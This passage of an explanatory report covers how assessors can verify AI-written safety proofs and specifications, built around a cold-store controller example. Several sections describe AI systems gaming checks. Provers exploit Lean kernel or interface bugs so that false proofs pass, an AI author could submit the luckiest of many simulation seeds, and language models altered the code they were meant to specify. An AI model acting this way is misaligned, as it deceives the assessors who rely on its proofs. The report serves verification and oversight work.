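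In practice the AI author would leave routine steps, such as arithmetic, to programs called tactics, and the proof assistant would expand the result into a complete proof for the kernel. A bug in a tactic may waste time, but the kernel still checks whatever the tactic produces. The AI author could also submit a hundred false limits, such as 6.02 °C, before it arrived at 6.05 °C, and the rejections would not weaken the final proof.

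### What an assessor still has to confirm

The AI provers discussed here mostly work in Lean, a proof assistant that mathematicians and programmers use. The Lean Language Reference, Lean's official manual, distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or mislead the reader. Its section *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category. This is a sensible precaution even if the AI has no bad intentions, because a system that searches for anything the checker will accept may come across a flaw in the checker.

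People who check a large AI-written proof commonly confirm that Lean and a tool called lean4checker both accept it, and that it uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Rute (2025), in *Checking large AI generated projects*, pointed out that these checks don't establish whether the statement is correct or whether the AI exploited a bug. An assessor of the cold-store proof would need to confirm four things.

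| What to confirm | How a submission could fail | What to use in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| The theorem is the agreed one | It covers one hour instead of 24 | A comparison with the assessor's own copy of the statement |
| There are no extra axioms or unfinished steps | It assumes that no heat leaks in, or skips the case where the cooling is off | A list of every axiom behind the proof, which also reveals skipped steps |
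| The definitions are unaltered | It changes what "+" means, so that a leak no longer warms the store | The assessor's own definitions, in a file that the AI author cannot change |
| A second checker accepts the proof | A bug in the kernel lets an invalid step through | A checker with separate code, such as nanoda |

Altered definitions are easy to miss because the theorem can look right. Rute (2025) showed in *A better Lean checker* that someone could redefine addition as multiplication and then "prove" that 1 + 0 = 0. The proof passed lean4checker and the axiom list, and Lean still displayed the theorem as 1 + 0 = 0. The kernel made no error, since 1 × 0 does equal 0, but the + symbol no longer meant addition.

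A tool called comparator covers most of the items in the table. The assessor writes the theorem, without a proof, in a trusted "challenge" file. Comparator builds the AI author's submission in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps hostile code away from the rest of the computer, and exports the proof in a plain format. Outside the sandbox, it replays the proof through Lean's kernel or a separate checker, or both. It also confirms that the theorem matches the challenge file and uses only permitted axioms. The sample configuration on Reservoir, Lean's package index, turns off the separate checker, so an assessor has to turn it on.

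To save time on long calculations, a Lean proof may run a compiled program and have the kernel accept the result without checking it. The proof then depends on the whole compiler as well as the kernel, and external checkers cannot repeat that step. Since version 4.29.0, Lean has recorded a separate axiom for each such calculation in the axiom list. An assessor can refuse these axioms and ask for a slower proof that the kernel checks in full.

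Lean Language Reference lists assumptions that remain even after all this. Lean's logic must be consistent, comparator and its sandbox must work, and the checkers must not all fail on the same proof. The challenge file must also match what people meant, which human reviewers must judge. According to an undated copy of comparator's documentation in Ecosyste.ms' *Comparator*, nobody had yet independently tested how well comparator resists malicious input.

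### Proofs that passed and should not have

In 2025, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model that writes Lean proofs, seems to have found a way to make Lean drop an error message, so that an unproved theorem looked accepted. Lean had never added the theorem to its stored results. Kudryashov and Rute (2025) discussed how DeepSeek could have missed this. Kudryashov suspected that the company had skipped normal compilation, but Rute replied that the faulty proof passed both compilation and lean4checker, which had no stored theorem to check.

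Morrison (2025), a Lean developer, classified the fault as a user-interface bug because nobody could use the apparent theorem to prove anything else. That distinction matters to Lean's developers, but it would not have helped an accreditor who saw no error and approved the controller. Lean 4.13.0 had already fixed the fault. A more general remedy is to require that the named theorem exists after the build, as comparator does.

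In December 2025 the mathematician Bogdan Grechuk complained that the growing list of precautions defeated one of the main purposes of Lean. Morrison (2025) answered that anyone who runs a result through lean4checker and comparator can be very confident in it. Seven months later, the kernel accepted a false proof that comparator alone could not stop.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published the proof, a supposed refutation of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even, or tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a small example and reported it, and the developers had a fix within an hour. De Moura's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (2026) explains that the kernel failed to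 check part of certain complicated definitions.

More surprisingly, the false refutation had also passed a week-old version of nanoda. That checker examined the part that Lean's kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated bug, and the proof exploited both bugs. Nanoda's developers had already fixed theirs, so an assessor using the current versions of both programs would have been protected even before Lean's fix was out. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

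AI systems have since found more such faults. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), release notes from September, describes three ways to prove a false statement. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found them with the company's internal models. Two were errors in the kernel, and the third was a memory-management error in Lean's runtime, the software that runs Lean programs. All three need a deliberately constructed input, so they are unimportant to a mathematician who checks her own work, but an accreditor who receives proofs from an AI system has to allow for them.

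The choice of second checker matters. One of the September proofs also fooled nanoda, although the developers believe that a third checker, lean4lean, does not have that bug. In the Collatz case, lean4lean shared the kernel's bug, but an up-to-date nanoda did not. According to the Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"*, lean4lean derives directly from Lean's kernel and is not really independent. Even so, running it alongside nanoda takes little effort and would have helped at least once. The Arena also tests checkers on deliberately invalid proofs and ranks them first by how many they wrongly accept.

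Some faults lie outside the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed a nonsensical proof of the theorem with Lean's check marks beside it. The security company found the fault, in a function that cuts text into pieces, while using GPT-5.6 to review code. The fault affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, and version 4.34.0 fixes it.

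Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes in discussing the Collatz case that other proof assistants have had similar bugs. Their record is still a good reason to prefer proofs to unchecked output, because each bug had a definite cause that developers could fix, and anyone who kept a certificate can recheck it with the repaired kernel. A capable AI author might still have found a bug that nobody else knows about. Using several checkers with separate code reduces that risk but doesn't remove it.

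### How much AI systems now prove

AI systems now produce more proofs than people can read. In May 2026, Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* reported that five journals had accepted articles based on proofs by AxiomProver. That count comes from Axiom Math, the company that makes the system. On 2 September, AxiomProver ranked first on Lean's public leaderboard of hard formalisation problems, with 264 solved.

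On 1 August, OpenAI published ten results on open problems, each with a formal proof. The document is 249 pages long, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). OpenAI says in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that the AI generated the mathematical arguments, while company staff helped prepare the manuscripts and the Lean proofs.

A much larger release followed on 6 October. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean formalisation.

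The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit at OpenAI with finding the error, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. The Infobae article also quotes the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but worries about the ones without Lean verification.

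A kernel would reject a proof step with the wrong sign, but somebody still has to check a manuscript that has no formal proof. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty of the manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, one of which had a Lean verification.

Turning an argument into a formal proof also takes effort. OpenAI said its model needed 88 hours to find its claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and 17 more to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. These figures suggest that formalisation is practical even for very hard mathematics, but they don't show that AI systems can prove much about a power grid, where the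 equations are less tidy and the claims worth proving may be false.

Published success rates also need careful reading. *ProofGate*, an audit of proofs from three AI provers, argues that these rates mix up whether a proof is faithful, whether its statement matches the problem, and whether the problem is vacuous, in which case proving it means little.

### Certificates that are neural networks

Proofs like the one for the cold store depend on somebody finding a simple bound, such as 6.05 °C. For a system with many interacting quantities and a neural network as its controller, there may be no bound simple enough to write down. In her 2026 programme thesis, Ammann therefore proposes neural certificates, in which the AI author trains a second network to serve as the bound.

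One common kind is a barrier certificate. It is a function *B* that assigns a number to every state of the system and meets three conditions:

- *B* is at most 0 in every starting state.
- *B* is above 0 in every unsafe state.
- No step of the system leads from a state where *B* is at most 0 to one where it is above 0.

A system that meets all three can never reach an unsafe state. For the cold store, *B*(*T*) = *T* − 6.05 works. It is at most −0.05 at the start and above 1.95 once the temperature exceeds 8 °C, and the short proofs above establish the third condition.

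A probabilistic specification needs a different function, *V*, which is never negative and is at least 1 in every unsafe state. If the average value of *V* after each step is no higher than its value before, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most the starting value of *V*. For the cold store's requirement of 0.999, the starting value would have to be 0.001 or less.

When *B* is a trained network, its developer usually adjusts it until the conditions hold at a large number of sample states. The conditions may still fail at a state between the samples. An assessor who knows only that the network passed at a million test points can confirm that the conditions hold at those points, but not at any others.

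A verification program can cover every state by dividing the range of states into boxes and calculating guaranteed limits on *B* within each box. If the limits are too loose to decide, it splits the box and tries again. The number of boxes can grow very quickly. Dividing each of ten quantities into ten intervals, for example, makes ten billion boxes. Good methods settle many boxes at once, but on a large network the program may still run out of time and leave the assessor without an answer.

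Ammann writes that people can check a neural certificate "far more cheaply than it can be found", while the checker stays small and trusted. That is plainly true of *T* − 6.05. But for a large network, the check can be a difficult search, and the program that does it may be much bigger than a kernel. An assessor can require the program to output a record of its reasoning that a small checker can replay, as some automated solvers already do. The record must also cover rounding in the deployed computer's arithmetic, or it will be a proof about a slightly different network. A neural certificate with such a record is as good as an ordinary proof. Otherwise, the assessor has to trust or qualify the verification program.

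### Estimates from sampling

If nobody can find a proof, a program can simulate the world model many times and count how often the specification fails. Suppose someone adds the door to the cold-store model, with a probability for each length of time it might stay open. The model gives only a range for the heat leak, so the assessor would also have to accept an assumption about how often each value occurs. A proof doesn't need that assumption because it covers the whole range.

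By the same calculation as for the AI author's test tasks, about 3,000 independent simulated days without a failure would then support the required probability of 0.999 with 95% confidence. An assessor can confirm the number of days, repeat the simulation and check the statistics. However, a run of lucky samples can still make a specification look true when it is false in the model, whereas no sound checker would accept a proof of it.

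Searching for a favourable result makes this risk much worse. A controller that fails on 2 days in 1,000, twice the permitted rate, has only about a 1 in 400 chance of showing no failure in 3,000 simulated days. But if the AI author tries 1,000 seeds for the random-number generator and submits the best run, the chance that at least one run shows no failure exceeds 90%. The assessor could reproduce that run exactly without detecting the search, but can prevent the problem by choosing the seed after the developer has fixed the model and the controller.

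Some methods move from one simulated day to a similar one instead of sampling days independently, and guarantee only that the estimate will approach the right answer if the program runs long enough. Such a program might spend a million steps on days with short deliveries before it reaches a day with a long delivery and a power cut. Until then, the estimate could look stable and still be wrong. An assessor can confirm the proof that the method converges and inspect the code, but cannot tell from either how close the current estimate is to the right answer.

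Dalrymple and colleagues place convergence in the limit at level 6 or 7 on their verifier scale. Level 8 also requires a formula for how much a finite run has left uncovered. A verifier that gives a sound bound on the probability of failure reaches level 9. They say strong guarantees need level 8 or higher, but their definition of guaranteed safe AI also allows a guarantee that holds only in the limit. An accreditor should follow the stricter statement, because a decision about a real cold store has to rest on a computation that has finished.

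## Which errors in a specification can be found mechanically?

A proof checker will accept a correct proof of a useless requirement, but other programs can find some faulty specifications before anyone relies on them. Even without information about the specification's subject, they can detect clauses that contradict each other or have no effect. To detect a clause that permits something dangerous or forbids something harmless, they need examples or code to compare it with, and a person who can say which behaviour is right.

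Suppose the pharmacy asks for a door alarm, and the AI author adds a second clause to the cold-store specification: "if the door has been open five minutes, the alarm sounds". To formalize the clause, the AI author adds a door variable to the world model, but no rule in the model ever changes its value from "closed". The clause therefore holds for any controller, including one with no alarm.

### Four defects and their tests

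| Defect | Example | Automatic test | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction: nothing can satisfy all the clauses | The cooling must always be on, and must be off at night | Search for one run that satisfies every clause | At least one such run exists |
| Vacuity: a clause holds only because its condition never arises in the model | The door-alarm clause | Search for a run in which the condition arises, or remove the alarm and repeat the proof | The condition can arise, and the alarm makes a difference |
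| Weakness: the specification allows unsafe behaviour | An alarm that beeps once satisfies the clause | Check that the specification rejects examples of bad behaviour | It rejects those examples |
| Excess strength: the specification forbids safe behaviour | The temperature must never rise by even 0.01 °C | Check that the specification accepts examples of good behaviour | It accepts those examples |

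A solver, a program that searches for values that make a set of formulas true, can test whether a specification contradicts itself, but this test can miss conflicts that arise only in some situations. Suppose one clause for a cold store requires the cooling to run whenever the temperature reading is 6 °C or more, and another requires it to stay off while the door is open, so that damp air doesn't freeze on the coils. The specification passes because the solver finds a day on which the door stays shut and both clauses hold. But if somebody opens the door when the reading is 6.5 °C, no controller can satisfy both clauses.

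A stricter test, called realisability, checks whether some controller could satisfy the specification whatever the staff and the weather do. It takes more computation, and this specification would pass it too, because the door in the AI author's model never opens. An assessor should therefore look for vacuous clauses before relying on this test.

Contradictory assumptions in the world model are much more dangerous than contradictory requirements, which rarely give false assurance because nobody can prove that a controller meets them. If the model contained the assumptions that the heat leak is at most 0.05 °C a minute and that it is at least 0.06 °C a minute, any conclusion would follow, and a kernel would accept a proof that the store never warms. The search for one possible run also exposes contradictory assumptions, so an assessor should apply it to the model on its own.

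### Finding the vacuous door clause

One way to expose the door clause is to delete the alarm from the controller and repeat the proof. The kernel still accepts the proof, which should fail when there is no alarm to sound. Another way is to have the solver search for a run in which the door has been open for five minutes. It finds none, which is more informative because it shows that the fault is in the model's door, not the alarm.

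*Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) traces the problem to 1994, when Beatty and Bryant called it "antecedent failure". *Bounded Loops* (2026) describes vacuity checking as a standard step in commercial model checkers, programs that check a property against every behaviour of a model. It adds that nothing equivalent exists for the hand-written checks that most AI agent software uses to decide whether a task is finished.

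Some clauses are true in every model, so they rule nothing out. In *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016) asked people who knew temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, to formalise a set of requirements. One was that at some time in the first 30 seconds, a vehicle should go over 100 and stay above 100 for 20 seconds. A participant wrote, in effect, that at some time in the first 30 seconds, *if* the speed is over 100, it stays there for 20 seconds. No vehicle can violate that. If the speed is ever 100 or less in those 30 seconds, the "if" part is false at that moment, so the formula is true. If the speed stays above 100 throughout, the formula is true at the start. A solver can find such errors without a world model by checking whether any possible run breaks the clause.

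A vacuous clause isn't always a mistake. The pharmacy might sensibly require an alarm whenever the temperature passes 8 °C. In the original model the temperature never passes 6.05 °C, so this clause is vacuous because the controller works. Ben-David and Kupferman note in *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results* that users find some vacuity results highly informative and others meaningless. An assessor therefore needs an explanation for each result. The developer could explain that the temperature alarm is a backup and prove separately that it works when the cooling fails.

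Purandare and Somenzi observe in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae* that vacuity often indicates a problem in the model or its environment, as well as in the property itself. With the door clause, a test of the specification found a gap in the world model, but it could do so only because the clause mentioned a door. Passing the test would not show that the model is accurate. If the AI author modelled the door as able to open but gave it a warming effect of 0.01 °C a minute instead of 0.30 °C, the clause's condition would arise and the test would pass.

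### Mutation testing

Mutation testing of a specification starts from a proof that a controller satisfies it. A program makes a small change to the specification, such as replacing ≤ with <, and repeats the proof. If the proof still succeeds with a stricter specification, the original allows behaviours that the stricter version forbids and the controller never shows. A person can then decide whether the specification should allow them.

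For the cold store, a tool might lower the limit from 8 °C to 7 °C. The proof still holds, because the modelled temperature never passes 6.05 °C. The two versions differ only for temperatures above 7 °C and up to 8 °C, so the pharmacist just has to decide whether the store may be at 7.5 °C. If one of the medicines spoils at 7 °C, the store may not be that warm, and the 8 °C limit was wrong.

The best-known system of this kind dates from 2024. Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, in *IronSpec*, combined three methods for programs in the verification language Dafny:

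- A quick automatic check flags specifications that leave some or all of a program's output unconstrained, or that ignore its input.
- Testers write small proofs that the specification accepts or rejects a particular case.
- A mutation tool discards changes that weaken the specification or make it vacuous, repeats the full proof for the rest, and shows the tester only the strictest survivors.

The researchers tried IronSpec on 14 specifications. Eight were small examples, several with deliberate errors, and six came from real verified systems. They found ten errors in the six real specifications, and the developers confirmed them. The automatic check first revealed signs of five errors, the small proofs of three, and mutation of two. For instance, the specification for an Amazon encryption library allowed the encryption routine to return a single zero byte for any message. The existing code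 did encrypt messages, but code that didn't could also have passed verification.

All three errors that the small proofs uncovered were in QBFT, a protocol that lets computers agree on a shared record even if some of them are malicious. The specification wrongly assumed that an attacker could forge certain messages and could not forward certain signatures. These errors partly cancelled out, so the safety proof passed. When the researchers let the attacker forward the signatures, the proof failed, and they constructed an attack that violated the safety property. In a guaranteed-safe design, an attacker's abilities would be part of the world model, so this is another case in which testing the specification revealed an error in the world model.

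The method takes some human work. The researchers judged 13 of the 61 surviving mutants to be false alarms, meaning that the developers had intended the weakness. Working through one error in a verified file system took them one to two hours, although they weren't experts in that system. That is little effort compared with building a verified system, but the method can miss errors. Goldweber and colleagues point out that there may be no surviving mutant if the specification and the code are both wrong and the code does no better than the specification requires. This is a particular concern when the same AI writes both the controller and the specification.

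### Comparing a specification with examples

The most direct way to test whether a specification is too weak or too strong is to check it against behaviours that people have labelled good or bad. For the door clause, a good run might have the door open for six minutes, with the alarm starting after five and stopping when somebody shuts the door. In one bad run, the alarm stays silent, and in another, it never stops. The clause accepts the good run and rejects the silent alarm, but it is too weak because it also accepts the alarm that never stops.

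A requirement that is too strong is usually a nuisance, because the proof fails or engineers build something better than anyone needs, but an assumption that is too strong can hide a danger. If the AI author wrote that the temperature stays at or below 8 °C "provided the door is shut", the guarantee would not cover any delivery, because the door has to open for each one. Labelled inputs expose this error if at least one has the door open and is labelled "the guarantee must cover this".

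*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a way to generate the bad examples automatically. The method alters the outputs in correct input-output pairs and counts how many of the altered outputs the specification rejects. This can catch weaknesses that reviewers miss. For example, expert reviewers had rated as "strong" a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, and no element to appear twice, so an empty result always satisfied it. In the same evaluation, automated scoring also exposed several specifications that people had mislabelled or copied incorrectly.

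Lahiri, a researcher at Microsoft, uses "intent formalization" to mean automatically translating what a user informally wants into specifications that a program can check. His article calls for research and draws mostly on work he took part in. In one earlier study, language models wrote postconditions, which are statements about what a program's result must satisfy, and these caught one in eight of the real bugs in a collection from large Java projects. This was useful for finding bugs, but a guarantee requires much more of a specification. Lahiri writes that "there is no oracle for specification correctness other than the user". In *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, Lahiri (2024) explains that no algorithm can guarantee that the specification matches the intent, because the specification is formal and the intent is informal.

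If an AI system has written two candidate specifications, a solver can search for a behaviour that one accepts and the other rejects, so that the user spends limited time only on cases that matter. Suppose one version of the alarm clause counts five minutes of continuous opening, and another counts five minutes in total within an hour. The solver might produce a delivery in which a driver opens the door three times for four minutes each, shutting it for ten seconds in between. Only the second version would require the alarm to sound. With the cooling on and no other heat leaking in, those openings would warm a store at 6 °C to about 8.4 °C. A pharmacist who saw this case would choose the version that counts the total, without needing to read either formula.

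TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped to develop, does this for ordinary code. It generates several candidate programs, finds an input for which their outputs differ and asks the user which output is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%. The study was small and used short programming exercises. The method also can't reveal an error that all the candidates share. If every version of the alarm clause depends on somebody being in the building to hear the alarm, comparing the versions won't expose that assumption.

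### How good are AI-written specifications?

Recent benchmarks use these tests to score AI authors. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 581 tasks from Codeforces, a programming contest site. For each task, the agent read a problem in ordinary English and wrote one formal condition for valid inputs and another for correct outputs. Hidden tests then checked whether the conditions accepted good cases and rejected bad ones. Many of the bad cases came from "hacks", inputs that contestants had devised to break each other's programs. A specification had to pass every test for its problem, about 230 on average.

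Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 77.8% of the tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex on 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1%. Three open-weight models scored between 21.5% and 25.5%. GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 76.6% if the benchmark had tested only whether specifications accepted good cases. Nearly a fifth of its specifications therefore accepted every good case but also at least one bad one, which is the dangerous kind of error for an accreditor. The model often understood the problem even when its specification was wrong, and it wrote a correct Python program for 153 of 187 such problems. Newer models would probably do better, but Agarwal and colleagues note that passing every test can't rule out errors the tests miss.

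(The terminology in this field is confusing. Lahiri calls a specification "sound" if it accepts all correct behaviour, whereas Agarwal and colleagues call it sound if it accepts *only* correct behaviour.)

Benchmarks that count every specification a verifier accepts can overstate success. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) gave six language models existing Java programs and asked for specifications that a verifier could confirm. It also ran two older tools that don't use language models. The programs came from two collections, of 120 and 662 methods. The verifier accepted 14,936 specifications, 14,187 of them from the language models. Of all those accepted, 22.7% had no postcondition, so they placed no requirement on the result. In 5.6%, a language model had changed the code it was supposed to describe. *Spec-Harness* then tested the specifications on correct results and on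 altered ones. Only 35.6% both held for most of the correct results and rejected most of the wrong ones.

Some of the models in that study were already old by 2026. The 35.6% is also approximate, since the automatic score agreed with the overall judgement of two doctoral students on 67 of the 100 specifications they rated by hand. Still, the number of empty specifications is a good reason not to count a successful proof as evidence about the specification. When Misu and colleagues gave AI agents the test results as feedback, the agents wrote adequate specifications for more tasks, as measured on tests they had not seen. An AI author could use the same feedback to repair a draft before an assessor sees it, if the assessor keeps some tests back.

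A benchmark can also be too harsh. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) argues that scoring by complete proofs underestimates language models, because the proof may fail for a good specification if it is hard to prove. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) tested 25 open-weight models on 26 specifications in TLA+, a language for describing systems with many interacting parts. Under one prompting method, 56 of 650 attempts (8.6%) passed the model checker. None passed under three other methods, but those failures came from missing modules and conflicts between file directories, so they don't measure how well the models understood the requirements.

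Other benchmarks use faulty programs as the bad examples. *Beyond Postconditions* (2025) counts a specification as complete only if a verifier rejects every altered version of the program. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) uses 500 contest problems and 1,403 programs, with at most one correct and two incorrect programs per problem. The incorrect programs contain real mistakes by contestants, though a language model rewrote the programs into a common format. Real mistakes are probably a better test of an alarm clause than changing 5 to 6, since people rarely make the kinds of errors a mutation tool generates.

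Human authors get specifications wrong too. An announcement of *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications* reports that random testing flagged about 10% of the human-written specifications in widely cited benchmarks as too weak. An AI author's score on such a benchmark depends partly on errors in the reference specifications.

These benchmarks consist mainly of short programs with known answers. They are fairly good evidence of how well an AI author can translate a clear problem into a formal language. A pharmacy's request for a safe cold store is much less complete than a contest problem, so the same AI author would probably do worse with it.

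### Tests that the AI author writes

The AI author could easily write the labelled examples too, but they might share its omissions, as might a simulator it wrote to validate its own model. For example, a thousand delivery days with the door shut would not test how the specification handles an open door.

In the closest measurement, Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-5.3-Codex to judge specifications it had written. Of 191 that compiled but were wrong, it approved 49, or about a quarter. This suggests that self-review is useful but far from sufficient. Some of the errors may be hard for any judge to see, so the result doesn't establish that the model missed them because it had made them. It also doesn't show whether another developer's model would miss the same ones.

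Tests from outside the AI author's work are safer. In *Verus-SpecGym*, contestants' hacks exposed faulty specifications that had passed all the official tests. For a cold store, the equivalents would be delivery logs, reports of spoiled stock, and cases from a pharmacist who hasn't seen the specification. The AI author can still translate these into formal language, and an assessor can check the translation case by case.

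### Requirements that nobody has thought of

The cold-store specification sets no lower limit on the temperature, a serious fault that all the tests described so far might miss. Freezing ruins insulin and many vaccines, yet a store at −10 °C satisfies the upper limit of 8 °C. That limit contradicts nothing and isn't vacuous, and small mutations of it lead only to questions about temperatures near 8 °C. A labelled example would expose the fault only if somebody had thought to include a frozen store.

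A program can make that thought more likely by searching for the most extreme runs that the specification allows and showing them to the pharmacist, who would object to −10 °C at once. The requirement would still come from her, not from the program.

This doesn't work for quantities the model leaves out. Some medicines also need protection from light. The cold-store model has no variable for light, so no run can include a lamp somebody left on. Light is also absent from the controller's code and from every other specification written for the same model. The pharmacist would have to think of the lamp without help from the tests.

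## What can human experts find when they review what an AI system wrote?

Human reviewers have to spot hazards like the lamp. They have to judge whether the formal text means what the pharmacy intended, and whether it leaves out a hazard or an assumption.

Reviewing a formal model takes knowledge of both the subject and the formal language, and few people have both. For example, a refrigeration engineer knows that staff open the door several times a day, but may not be able to tell from the formulas that the door in the model never moves. A logician can see that at once but may have no reason to find it odd. Even when they review the model together, they will find the fault only if the logician mentions the door, which looks like a routine detail to her, or the engineer asks about it, though the answer seems obvious to him.

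### How well people read formal specifications

*STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested whether people can tell from a formal specification if a system will behave acceptably. The 62 participants came from the general public and from research groups in formal methods. Each judged 30 cases of a capture-the-flag game on a grid, with a specification for each case written in signal temporal logic, a logic for quantities that vary over time. Participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win the game, some plan could meet it and still lose, or no plan could meet it.

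On average, participants were right in 45% of cases. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants were right about most of the valid specifications but wrong about most of those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they had found one winning plan. A reviewer of the cold-store model would make the same mistake if they imagined one quiet day with the door shut and then approved it.

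The experiment presented specifications as formulas, indented English text or decision trees. Participants tended to prefer the English, but the format did not significantly affect their accuracy. This suggests that a plain-language version may not make a specification easier to review correctly. Familiarity with formal methods helped, though scores varied a lot among the 13 participants who knew the subject well. Those participants were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

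The task was new to everyone in the study, and Siu and colleagues decline to apply their figures directly to real validation work. An accreditor's reviewers would have more time and more at stake, but also far more to read, since the study's specifications had only 17 to 49 symbols.

*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) studied how people misunderstand linear temporal logic, a simpler language built on words such as "always", "eventually" and "until". The project began after two of the researchers saw a roboticist make a mistake while explaining the logic in a talk, and neither he nor the audience noticed. A first round with 90 students in 2020 suggested which misconceptions to look for. Three later rounds measured how often people mistranslated short formulas.

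| Participants | Formula into English: wrong | English into formula: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers who knew the logic, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, 2022 | 24% | 47% |

Reading was easier than writing, which supports having an AI system write and people review. But some of the reading errors would be serious in a world model. Suppose the cold-store model contains the formula "the door is open *until* somebody shuts it", which in this logic guarantees that somebody does shut it. Half of the 2021 students, nine of the eleven 2022 students and two of the researchers missed that guarantee in similar formulas. A reviewer who made the same mistake would not notice that the model rules out a door that stays open all night.

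People in every group also read some formulas as if they began with "always" when they did not. Without "always" in front, a formula that means "if the door has been open five minutes, the alarm sounds" applies only to the first moment of the day.

The error rates are lower than in the capture-the-flag study, probably because Greenman and colleagues asked what a short formula means, whereas Siu and colleagues asked whether everything a formula allows is acceptable. An accreditor needs to answer the second question, which is harder. Familiar subject matter may not help. Siu and colleagues cite experiments by Vinter in which computer scientists trained in the specification language Z fell back on everyday reasoning when a formula referred to things in the real world. Years of experience predicted accuracy better than the kind of training people had received.

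### Errors that experts missed

Mathematicians who state theorems in Lean do similar work under better conditions, because they start from precise text and many of them know both the subject and Lean. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues wrote 50 such statements by hand over ten months for *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026). They mostly chose theorems that were easy to state in Lean, and they reviewed every statement in depth.

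The team then ran three AI audits on each statement, two with Claude Fable 5 and one with GPT-5.6 Sol, and checked the findings themselves. The audits found mistakes in 11 of the 50 statements. So *p*(1 − *d*), the notation used earlier for errors that get past later checks, was at least 0.22 after expert review, even though the people who wrote the text were careful and wanted it to be right. Browning and colleagues don't say how many mistakes their own review had already caught, so this figure isn't enough to calculate *d*.

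The audits also found seven published papers in which a theorem was false as printed because it lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. One theorem gives an upper limit proportional to the logarithm of a certain size. If the size is 1, the limit is 0, which is impossible to meet. Expert readers presumably assumed that the size was at least 2. Similarly, an engineer reviewing a model of a cold store can assume it has a door when the model omits one, because every cold store she has worked on had one.

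*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of 7,559 Lean statements in Google DeepMind's repository. People who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics must review every contribution, but contributors still had to fix 291 misformalisations, which are statements that fail to capture the intended mathematics. Browning and colleagues count 511 merged fixes by 2 October 2026. Neither count gives an error rate, because one statement may need several fixes and nobody knows how many faults remain.

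The paper sorts misformalisations by where the error arose, and the same division works for the cold store.

| Origin of the error | Cold-store example | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Translation: the request was clear, but the formal text differs from it | A limit of 8 °C at all times becomes a limit on the daily average | Somebody who reads the formal language |
| Underspecified: the request left something open | "Open five minutes" could mean at a stretch or in total | Somebody who sees both readings and asks the pharmacy |
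| Source: the request itself was wrong | The pharmacy asks for 8 °C, but one medicine spoils at 7 °C | Somebody who knows the medicines |

At least 83% of the fixed errors were translation errors. Reviewers can find them by comparing two texts, so the share may be high partly because these errors are the easiest to find.

Many of the errors were found because DeepMind's AlphaProof and other automated provers regularly try to prove and disprove the statements in the collection. When the maintainers inspect the results, they mostly find that somebody stated a problem wrongly. An accreditor has no equivalent way to find most faults in a world model. A prover can refute a false claim about numbers, but it cannot refute a model of a building with no door, because that model is consistent.

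Errors that make a problem easier can go unnoticed for years. Researchers had long used miniF2F, a set of 488 competition problems, to compare AI provers when Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, checked every formal statement against its English original by hand. They corrected more than 300. Sixteen problems were impossible to prove as written. Many of the other corrections concerned simplifications, such as a helpful extra assumption or a formal version that gave away the answer. Some simplifications may have been deliberate, so the corrections should not all be counted as careless mistakes. But developers whose provers did well on the easier versions had little reason to check them closely, and a developer whose controller has passed a weak specification has just as little reason to check that specification.

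### Erdős problem 124

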